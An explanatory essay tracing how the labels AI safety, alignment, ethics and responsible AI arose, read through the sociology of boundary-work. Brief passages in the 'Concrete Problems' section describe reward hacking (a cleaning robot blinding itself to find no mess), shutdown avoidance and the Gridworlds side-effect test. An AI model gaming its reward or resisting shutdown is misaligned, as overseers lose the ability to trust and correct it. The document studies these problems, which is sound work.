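# Boundary-work and the changing labels of AI safety, alignment, ethics and responsible AI

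## What boundary-work is and how to recognise it in a label

Boundary-work is what members of a field do to draw, move or defend the line between their own work and other people's, usually to gain authority, resources or independence. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the term to describe how scientists talk about science in public, and sociologists have since applied it to nurses, auditors, radiologists and many others. People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) also do boundary-work. Since about 2000 they have worked under four main names: AI safety, AI alignment, AI ethics and responsible AI. The names overlap, their meanings have shifted, and money, standing or access to government has often depended on which name a group could claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*,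 use Gieryn's term for the way these communities police who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

### How people decide what counts as science

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers and sociologists looked for the feature that sets science apart from other ways of gaining knowledge. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could in principle refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to social norms, including disinterestedness and organised scepticism. No proposal won general agreement, because the proposed features were also found outside science or were missing from much of what scientists do. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan declared the search hopeless. Pigliucci wrote a direct reply to Laudan, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* describes later attempts to clarify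 the concept without a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers still have no agreed criterion, though they may yet find one.

Gieryn noticed that people routinely decide what counts as science, even though the problem of distinguishing it from non-science is unsolved. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Careers and grants depend on these decisions, so he asked how people make them in practice. He studied what scientists say about science to the public or politicians, looking at which traits they single out and whom they contrast themselves with.

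His longest example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to lay and scientific audiences. British scientists had few career openings and laboratories, and Tyndall wanted more public support for both. The churches were one obstacle, because they had authority over how people explained nature and over what many institutions taught. The government called for public prayer when cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and the clergy gave prayer the credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall backed an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for one selected hospital and investigators would compare its death rates before and after. Engineers and craftsmen were another obstacle, because many Britons believed that practical men had produced the steam engine and the telegraph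 without help from scientists, and saw no reason to pay for research. Tyndall competed with engineers directly as scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, where their advice prevailed, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

Tyndall presented science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion. He said it improved the material life of the nation and checked its theories against observed facts, while religion relied on unseen forces. When he contrasted science with mechanics, he said nearly the reverse. He now described science as theoretical, because it went beyond visible facts to causes that nobody can see. A brewer knew from long experience which conditions produce good beer, but not why, and could lose whole batches without finding out the reason. Tyndall also argued that science didn't need to be useful, any more than Homer's *Iliad* did.

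William Gladstone, prime minister for much of this period, argued that if research led to profitable inventions, industrialists could pay for it. The second description avoided this objection by presenting science as high culture. It may also have been better received at Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the political elite and were unlikely to want a subject advertised as a way to make money. Gieryn calls the goal here *expansion*, which means claiming authority over areas that others control. By 1914 civil research received £2 million of public money, 3.6 percent of all civil spending, and he thinks Tyndall's rhetoric helped. This is the weakest part of his case, because Tyndall had been dead for two decades and Gieryn does not separate the effect of the speeches from other reasons the government might have had for paying.

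*Monopolization* is the exclusion of rivals who claim to belong already. The example is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, that an organ's size measures the strength of its faculty, and that they could therefore read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Until at least 1820, their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies tried to discredit him. They said that his religious ambitions had corrupted his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. Combe linked the cerebellum to sexual activity and expected it to be larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, and Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe also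 told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, while his opponents insisted that only trained experts could judge.

Combe did not get the chair of logic at the university, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section. Yet some phrenological ideas passed into respectable physiological psychology without him. Ideas and people can cross a boundary separately, which matters a good deal when the boundary is a label.

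Phrenology was wrong, and Hamilton's findings were a good reason to doubt it. Gieryn argues that the anatomists also had reputations and a division of university labour to protect, and that these interests favoured the same conclusion as the evidence. We cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

The third goal is *protection of autonomy*, keeping outsiders from controlling the work. In 1982 Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build up its forces, and in August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers planned for an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel published its response in September. It distinguished producing scientific knowledge, which it said happened mainly in universities, from using that knowledge in hardware. It attributed the leaks to the hardware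 side, through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that university research should stay free of restrictions. But the panel also told legislators that American technology depended on university science, and noted that federal funding for universities had levelled off about 15 years earlier. It thus separated basic from applied research when discussing controls, but emphasised the connection between them when discussing funding. Gieryn wrote before it was clear whether this had worked; in early 1983 the administration was still reviewing how to control such papers.

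None of this makes the speakers dishonest, and Gieryn says that nobody can accuse them of "bad faith". Science is both practical and theoretical, so a scientist who stresses one side to one audience is still describing something true. Scientists draw on tensions inside the field for their descriptions, and their interests guide which ones they choose. Hoffman, writing about the same line between basic and applied research, also observes that work which counts as basic in one setting may count as applied in another, and argues that no single form of the boundary is the true one.

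The 1983 article has two limits that matter when applying it to AI. First, all three of its cases concern the boundary between science and non-science. Gieryn expected the idea to hold for disputes between disciplines and specialties as well, and he later studied such disputes in the US Congress's decisions on research funding, but the article itself includes no such case. Second, he infers a speaker's interest largely from how well a description fits the obstacle the speaker faces, and a reader with a little ingenuity can find an interest behind almost any description.

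### When a shared word helps people cooperate

Groups can cooperate across a boundary as well as use it against each other. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where people with very different aims worked together. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about how the environment shapes species. Annie Alexander, its founder, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife and cared little about the theories. Amateur collectors enjoyed the camping trips, and trappers wanted to be paid.

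Star and Griesemer explain the cooperation partly by Grinnell's strict rules for labelling and preserving specimens, which amateurs could follow without knowing evolutionary theory, and partly by *boundary objects*. These are things or terms that different groups use in different ways but that are stable enough for them to cooperate around. California was one, because its outline was the same on the collectors' maps, which showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps, which showed shaded ecological "life zones". Other kinds include indexed collections that each group can use for its own purposes, standard forms, and deliberately vague general types. The idea of a species, for example, describes no single specimen exactly, which is why different groups can use it.

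By the standard in Star (2010), *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, the phrase "AI safety" is not a boundary object on its own, even though engineers, philosophers and civil servants all use it and do not all mean the same thing by it. Star complained that later writers had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the model, which also covers the working arrangements that groups share and how they move between a loose common version of the object and tighter local ones. A conference, a call for grant proposals or a government institute that carries the phrase might qualify.

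Langley, Lindberg and colleagues (2019), in *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations, and Organizations*, reviewed 160 articles and sorted boundary-work by its purpose. *Competitive* boundary-work seeks an advantage over others and includes all of Gieryn's cases. Radiologists did this when they made sure that hospitals installed the new MRI and CT scanners only in radiology departments. *Collaborative* boundary-work adjusts or ignores a boundary so that people can work together, as when nurses do part of a doctor's job because a patient needs it. In *configurational* boundary-work, somebody outside or above the groups rearranges the boundaries between them. In British Columbia, for example, a logging company in a long fight with environmentalists set up temporary projects, apart from its daily business, in which both sides could try other ways of harvesting. In AI, funders, ministries and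 company executives are best placed to do this, since they can merge two communities or split one by renaming a programme.

Two of the cases that Langley and colleagues review are about labels. Futurists first widened the meaning of "nanotechnology" to attract money and members. They then had to compete for the money with scientists who did not share their outlook, and the meaning narrowed. In "augmented reality", early participants used definitions to claim the new field, businesses that arrived later played down the academic definitions, and an agreement reached at one meeting could break down at the next. A label's meaning can therefore widen and narrow within one field as much because of who has joined as because of new discoveries.

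Langley and colleagues add that the forms of boundary-work mix in practice and that people vary in how deliberately they act. Much boundary-work is routine, and open conflict may be prominent in the literature partly because researchers prefer dramatic cases. Any history of AI labels risks the same bias, because public quarrels are better documented than quiet cooperation.

### The four labels

*AI safety* can mean preventing any harm from AI systems or, more narrowly, preventing catastrophe from advanced ones. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but find that the community often treats work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field.

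*AI alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend (intent alignment) or what is good by some set of values (value alignment). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes alignment as the initial focus of AI safety research.

*AI ethics* is the research community concerned mainly with accountability and with bias, injustice and other harms from systems already in use. Its two main venues are the conferences on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both founded in 2018.

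*Responsible AI* is the name that companies, armed forces and funders give to their internal rules and teams for preventing harm. Some scholars, including Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, instead use it as an umbrella term for safety and ethics.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of an AI safety community with roots in effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues note that others often cast this community as the direct opponent of AI ethics.

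Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger that is useful for reading any of these labels. The *manifest* concept is the one people believe they are applying, and the *operative* concept is the one that determines how they sort actual cases. An institute's website will usually give the manifest concept of AI safety, but readers have to infer the operative one from what the institute funds, publishes and turns away.

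### Questions to ask of a label, and other explanations to rule out

When a label appears, or its meaning moves, four questions bring out whether boundary-work was involved:

1. Who proposed the word or the new meaning, and what reason did they give?
2. What resource depended on it, such as a grant, a post, a legal power or a seat at a meeting?
3. Whom did it let in, and whom did it shut out?
4. Did the research change afterwards?

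The stated reason for a new label deserves attention even where money was plainly at stake. If Gieryn is right about good faith, people usually believed the reasons they gave, and we can compare those reasons with what they did next. His own cases help least in judging whether boundary-work changes the research itself. Tyndall's speeches show how he wanted the public to see science, but not whether anybody ran a different experiment because of them. A new label may likewise change only the heading on a paper, or it may change who gets hired and, some years later, the topics they study.

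A change in usage proves little by itself. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher recalls a conversation with someone who claimed to do only alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This sounds like monopolization, with "safety" used for people the speaker would rather not be associated with, but the anecdote leaves out who changed how the words were used, whether a job or a grant was involved, and whether the research was any different. Such a remark can also have less political explanations.

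AI ethics and AI safety may have separate labels simply because they are different subjects, which would need no sociological explanation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that AI ethics research had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. The comparison depends partly on the labels themselves, because the ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT and most of the safety papers came from a chosen list of laboratories and individual researchers. Differences in subject also wouldn't explain why someone draws the line in different places for different audiences, as Tyndall did with science.

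Meanings also drift without anyone pushing them. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes the names as moving in waves, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and takes this instability as one sign that these communities have not yet consolidated into disciplines. Such drift should be gradual, have no obvious author, and be just as common among people who had nothing to gain from it. Drift is a poor explanation when a signed document changes a definition in the same month that a budget changes.

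A label can also change because the technology has changed. *Studying People to Study AI* dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, as organisations were starting to adopt AI systems in practice. A researcher who turns from imagined future machines to ones already in use may take up a new label simply because the object of study is new. If so, the label should appear after the new systems do, and rival groups studying the same systems should tend to adopt it too.

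Subject matter, drift and technology can each help explain a label even when boundary-work is also involved. Gieryn's account requires such an overlap, since his speakers needed real tensions in science to draw on. A case for boundary-work therefore needs both a label that served someone's interest and evidence that the other three explanations don't account for, such as a definition that changes with the audience, or a new name that arrives with new money while the same people continue the same research.

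## From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety", 2000 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, called the subject "Friendly AI" rather than AI safety. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. Its staff expected that an AI above some threshold could improve its own design, and that each improvement would help it make the next. They called this process an intelligence explosion. They used "Friendly AI" as a technical term for an AI that would have goals that benefit people and would keep those goals however often it rewrote itself.

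Writers inside and outside the institute treated this as a problem in ethics. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, took the institute's text *Creating Friendly AI* as a theory of how to make artificial agents behave well, judged it insufficient and offered their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed how to make sure that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence, alongside near-term ethical issues and the moral status of machines. The institute's own *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommended a way of developing a "machine ethics" fit for an intelligence explosion. Around 2011, "ethics" was an ordinary heading for work on superintelligence, though a different community later claimed the word.

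### Safety engineering as a rival to machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, preferred the label "safety engineering". In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, a paper from a 2011 conference, Yampolskiy (2013) argued that it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or hold rights, at a time when machine ethics and robot rights were becoming fashionable. He proposed "a new science of safety engineering" and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

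This looks like Gieryn's monopolization, since Yampolskiy dismissed a rival approach to the same machines and claimed the status of engineering for his own approach. But he had not settled on the label. His other paper in the same volume, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), reviews proposals for dealing with superintelligence, and its keywords are "AI-Box", "Friendliness", "Machine Ethics" and "Singularity Paradox".

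Yampolskiy then wrote a second version of the proposal with Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists some of the competing names of the previous decade, among them machine ethics, computer ethics, robot ethics, machine morals and "ethicALife". Yampolskiy alone had asked for systems that could prove their own safety. He and Fox instead asked for systems that would provably retain "human-friendly values", and they rejected proposals that only constrain what an AI does. The second version is therefore very close to Friendly AI, although its title presents it as engineering.

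### The Singularity Institute looks for a new name

On 19 June 2012 the institute asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with its supporters, to *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. According to the post, a potential supporter had sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book had tied the word to ever-accelerating technological change. The institute's argument did not depend on Kurzweil's projections, and the post asked how many other people the name had put off. It listed four alternatives, the first of which was "The Center for AI Safety".

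Several readers said this name described the institute's work best. One found "safety" too vague and thought of parents telling children to fasten their seatbelts. Some defended "Friendly", but others warned that outsiders would imagine androids designed to be people's friends. Another reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name alone.

A hostile commenter objected that it would be "nothing short of lying" for the institute to call itself a centre for AI safety, because it did nothing about the safety of self-driving cars and had no plans to. The commenter argued that an honest organisation would first decide to work on such things and then choose a name to match. Some readers dismissed the commenter as a troll, but one conceded the point on the grounds that most people understand "AI" to mean limited, present-day systems. The objection shows that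 by 2012 "AI safety" already sounded broader than the concern it was supposed to name.

MIRI (2013) announced in January that the organisation was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The immediate reason was that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. The staff had also done market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They therefore picked a name that revealed little, modelled on names like the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, and left the mission unchanged.

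MIRI's work did change at about this time. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute moved in 2013 from public outreach towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI had said that its new name reflected its shift to technical research. That research was still about superintelligence, and the staff had only removed the part of the name that researchers found embarrassing. By June 2015 Nate Soares, the new executive director, was describing the institute's subject as "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

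### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

Between those two dates, leading AI researchers had agreed to discuss the subject in public. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. None of the eleven came from MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the event. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission.

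Most of the sessions would have suited an ordinary academic meeting. Economists discussed jobs, lawyers discussed liability for self-driving car crashes, and AI researchers discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI. The session on the intelligence explosion was on the second afternoon. Its speakers included Nick Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. One of the questions was whether "friendly AI" was possible.

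On 11 January the organisers published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Most of the letter describes the progress and promise of AI. It recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explains the phrase by adding: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "avoiding potential pitfalls" but does not name any. The words "safety", "risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "friendly" do not appear in it.

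More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading neural network researchers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also signed, and their names appear well down the list of prominent signatories. *AI Magazine* reprinted the text as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) and credited it to the first ten signatories, all of them university professors, company founders or industrial researchers.

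The detail was in an attached agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out in two parts. The short-term part covers unemployment and inequality, law, privacy, autonomous weapons and four kinds of technical robustness:

- *Verification* asks whether the engineers built the system correctly.
- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system.
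- *Security* concerns deliberate attacks.
- *Control* concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt out and collects it again. The long-term part applies the same four headings to much more capable systems and cites several MIRI papers. Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence at the very end, where they quote an earlier expert panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. They argue that research is worthwhile even so, just as home insurance is worthwhile when a fire is unlikely. They also deny that their agenda is "anti-AI", which suggests they were trying to avoid a reputation for opposing AI.

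The letter and agenda together come close to what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object. The letter was general enough for everyone to sign, and a labour economist, a specialist in software verification and a MIRI mathematician could each find their own work in the agenda. The two documents also attracted funding, with Musk giving $10 million for research soon afterwards.

Other people described the letter in terms that the signatories had left out. A news report of 12 January was headlined *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) noted that the institute behind the letter worked on existential risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had supported the conference, and its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015)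 divided the signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers". Its examples of AI safety researchers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, so in January 2015, at least in this circle, the term meant people who worried about superintelligence.

The organisers seem to have changed what they called the event within the year. Galef (2015) announced it in January under the title *AI Conference*. The fuller page, dated October, is headed "AI safety conference".

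### "Concrete Problems" and the cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave "AI safety" a meaning that a machine-learning researcher could work with, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The paper is about *accidents*, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from mistakes in how people design or train an AI system. The researchers equated reducing the risk of accidents with what public discussion often called AI safety.

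They acknowledged that this discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. In their opinion nobody needed such extreme scenarios to talk productively about accidents, and the scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their own examples concern an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

1. *Avoiding negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish.
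2. *Avoiding reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
3. *Scalable oversight.* It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
4. *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
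5. *Robustness to distributional shift.* Cleaning habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer can recognise good behaviour but checking it takes a lot of resources. In the last two cases, the objective may be right, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from gaps in what it has learned.

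The discussion of side effects turns an old worry into a technical exercise. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but cannot list everything else it might break, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would try to stop all change, including changes made by people. An improved version compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

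Another approach penalises an agent's influence, measured as empowerment, which is the maximum information that the agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. This fails too, because a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has two settings and so adds only one bit of empowerment. The shutdown problem, how to stop an agent from preventing people from switching it off, also appears here as one application of a method for avoiding side effects. Readers could study these problems without having a view on whether AI might kill everyone.

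That opened the field to people who already worked on robust statistics, risk-sensitive decisions or safe exploration, and Amodei and colleagues reviewed this existing literature. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Others soon built such experiments, so in this case the change of wording went with a change in what people built and measured. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for side effects with a small computer game, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent has to move a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal. The experimenters also keep a separate performance score, from which they subtract 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it is stuck in a corner, so an agent can earn full reward and still fail on safety.

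Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but excluded it from the class of problems they were discussing. The Puerto Rico agenda had covered several of these subjects alongside technical robustness. "Concrete Problems" therefore extended AI safety further into machine learning but left out most of what AI ethics researchers would study.

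Changes in technology explain part of this. Amodei and colleagues pointed to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and to agents with more autonomy and more complex surroundings. A program that only makes recommendations to a human user has few opportunities to cause damage, such as breaking a vase. They suggested that some of the five problems had received little study because earlier systems were too simple to have them. A researcher could have taken up these problems in 2016 solely because of the changes in technology, without considering anyone's reputation.

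### Krueger's account of why the word changed

In 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that people worried about extinction had adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to legitimise their concern by broadening it to cover problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites "Concrete Problems" as an example and calls the effort partly successful. He says others later popularised "AI existential safety", meaning work on existential risk alone, to counter this dilution.

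Krueger describes himself as a long-time member of the existential safety community, so he was well placed to hear why people chose their words. But he was writing about a decade later, and he presents the motive as his own interpretation.

Krueger's date is too late for the word "safety". Yampolskiy was using "safety engineering" in the early 2010s, the Singularity Institute considered the name "The Center for AI Safety" in 2012, and in January 2015 CSER used "AI safety researchers" for the people whose concern Krueger thinks the phrase was meant to broaden. His date fits the wider meaning much better. The 2015 agenda put ordinary robustness research beside superintelligence, and the 2016 paper placed that research under the heading of safety.

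The documents only partly support his account of the motive. They contain plenty of anxiety about respectability, from the academic who dismissed the Singularity Institute to the researchers who disliked a "partisan" name. But MIRI responded with a name that mentioned neither safety nor danger, and the Puerto Rico signatories won the AI establishment's support with "robust and beneficial". Amodei and colleagues gave precision and usefulness as their reasons. Those reasons are believable, since experiments followed, but they don't rule out a wish for legitimacy. None of these documents records a decision to adopt "safety" as a strategy. The evidence fits a search for acceptable language over several years better than a single plan.

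The evidence supports Krueger's judgment of "partly successful". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field of AI safety by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and in the next sentence names "Concrete Problems" as its landmark paper. Krueger wrote in his doctoral thesis that year that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, but that the more specific term "alignment" was overtaking it. The narrow meaning therefore survived alongside the broad one, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini still found both in use in 2025.

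Krueger's account is almost the only source for the later history of "AI existential safety", although the added adjective would have been unnecessary if "safety" still meant only existential safety. He recalls that when he became a research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal accepted the description "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". The broad label therefore included someone the narrow one would have excluded, as Krueger says its promoters intended.

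Krueger also dislikes the older division into "short-term" and "long-term" safety, which both the Puerto Rico agenda and Soares used. He objects that it grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes, which he regards as almost entirely separate fields, and implied that extinction was a distant concern. The division had made the subject easier to present in 2015, when researchers who doubted that superintelligence was near could support the short-term work and leave the rest for later.

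### How the community produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who kept the narrow meaning. Their 2024 article describes an "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, which formed as groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged. The summary that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gave of the work in progress lists the four places where they looked:

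- *Web forums and career advice*, which bring people in and direct them to jobs.
- *Forecasting*, which produces estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and what it might do.
- *Research papers on AI safety*, which turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- *Prize competitions*, which pay people to work on questions that the organisers choose.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the connections with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while reading safety papers that forum members have posted. The student realises only later that the same community has shaped all these decisions. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the forum LessWrong, reports that moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and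 readers then vote posts up or down.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed wanted to know how a small, close community would use the money to reach academia, the press and government. Some computer science professors had treated it as just another research grant without asking about the ideas behind it. Ahmed also reported seeing forum users advise one another to omit or play down a project's connection with effective altruism, but gave no count of such cases. If the practice was common, "AI safety" sometimes served as a more presentable name for work that came out of effective altruism, much as Krueger describes.

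The method limits what the study can establish. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with neighbouring ones. Their choice of sites also favours people with ties to effective altruism. They would be much less likely to find an engineer who came to safety through "Concrete Problems", publishes at machine-learning conferences and never reads the forums. The account also comes from outside the community it describes. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that "AI ethics" was perhaps the right label for her own community, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too general, which the editors saw as pressure not to criticise.

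Some people in the field accept part of the criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their community had made, and insularity was among the answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* later argued that by building their own intellectual system, researchers worried about existential risk had escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader disagreed in a comment published by Transformer, saying that most participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the programme sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning meetings. The comment was not a reply to Ahmed and colleagues, but if it is right, reviewers outside the community judge much of its work, which would make its culture less separate than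 they describe.

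## How "alignment" moved from superintelligence to product training

In late 2014, Stuart Russell and MIRI both began using "alignment" in their public writing to mean the problem of getting very capable machines to pursue the right goals. In January 2022, OpenAI used "alignment" for the training that made its language models follow customers' instructions. This made alignment a respectable research topic, but people now disagree about what an "aligned" system is.

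### Who introduced the word

The phrase "value alignment" is older than 2014. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, applied it to the familiar economic problem of delegating a task to an agent who has different values and can't be fully trusted. In their version, a user delegates to a machine. According to the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, which traces the term's history, their paper had only 18 citations, so it probably did little to spread the phrase.

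Russell (2014) dismissed fears of machine consciousness in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay published on Edge.org on 14 November 2014. He worried instead about machines that make excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can set, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Russell wanted researchers to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He also thought they would have to solve the value alignment problem for relatively unintelligent systems that work around people, so he did not use "alignment" only for superintelligence.

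MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, dated 23 December 2014, introduced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a report by two of its researchers, Soares and Fallenstein. They used "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". They added that it was not enough for a system to seem to meet this standard, because its designers also needed a theoretical understanding of why they could trust it. To show the limits of testing, they described a search program whose task was to design an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, a solution it could not have found on a simulated board. Their research topics were abstract, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

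It is still unclear who chose the word. In the thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone from MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to them in 2014. Another contributor asked Russell at an event and reported that he denied coining it. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay came out between those dates, which is consistent with either account. MIRI left out "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching machines human values was the whole problem.

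### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers behind "Concrete Problems", called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he changed to "alignment" after an email discussion in which a MIRI staff member objected to "control". On 7 April 2018 he published a definition under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators.

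The definition concerns only what the AI is trying to do, so it leaves out three things that people often expect the word to cover:

- *Mistakes.* If A thinks that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned. A could even build an unaligned AI by accident while trying to build an aligned one.
- *Competence.* If A learns more about H, it becomes a better assistant but not a more aligned one.
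- *Whose values count, and which are right.* H is whoever operates the system. An aligned AI would try to work out what is right if H wanted it to, and might fail.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knew how to apply words like "motive" to a machine. The definition excludes confining an AI with different preferences to a secure computer, because that doesn't change what the AI is trying to do.

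This is intent alignment, whereas Russell's essay was about value alignment, in which the standard is humanity's values and no single operator can set it. People were already confusing the two before any language model could follow instructions. According to *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), AI researchers who spoke of "value-aligned AI" typically said, when pressed, that they meant the user's values, which an economist would call preferences.

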